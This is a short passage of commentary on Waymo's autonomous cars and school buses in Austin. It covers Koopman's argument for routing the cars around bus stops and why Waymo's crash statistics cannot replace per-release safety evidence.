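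Koopman has a good answer to this argument. He says Waymo could have kept driving and avoided the buses. Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, and school districts publish their stops and times. Routing cars away from streets with school buses would have kept most of the safety benefit and removed much of the danger to children. He would also hold the cars to his standard of a careful, competent driver in each situation, not just on average.

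Waymo has answered questions about school buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. But it explains on its safety page that crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses the tests and safety case completed before each release for that purpose. Its crash record therefore cannot replace evidence that a new release waits for school buses, stops before deep water and stays out of closed lanes.
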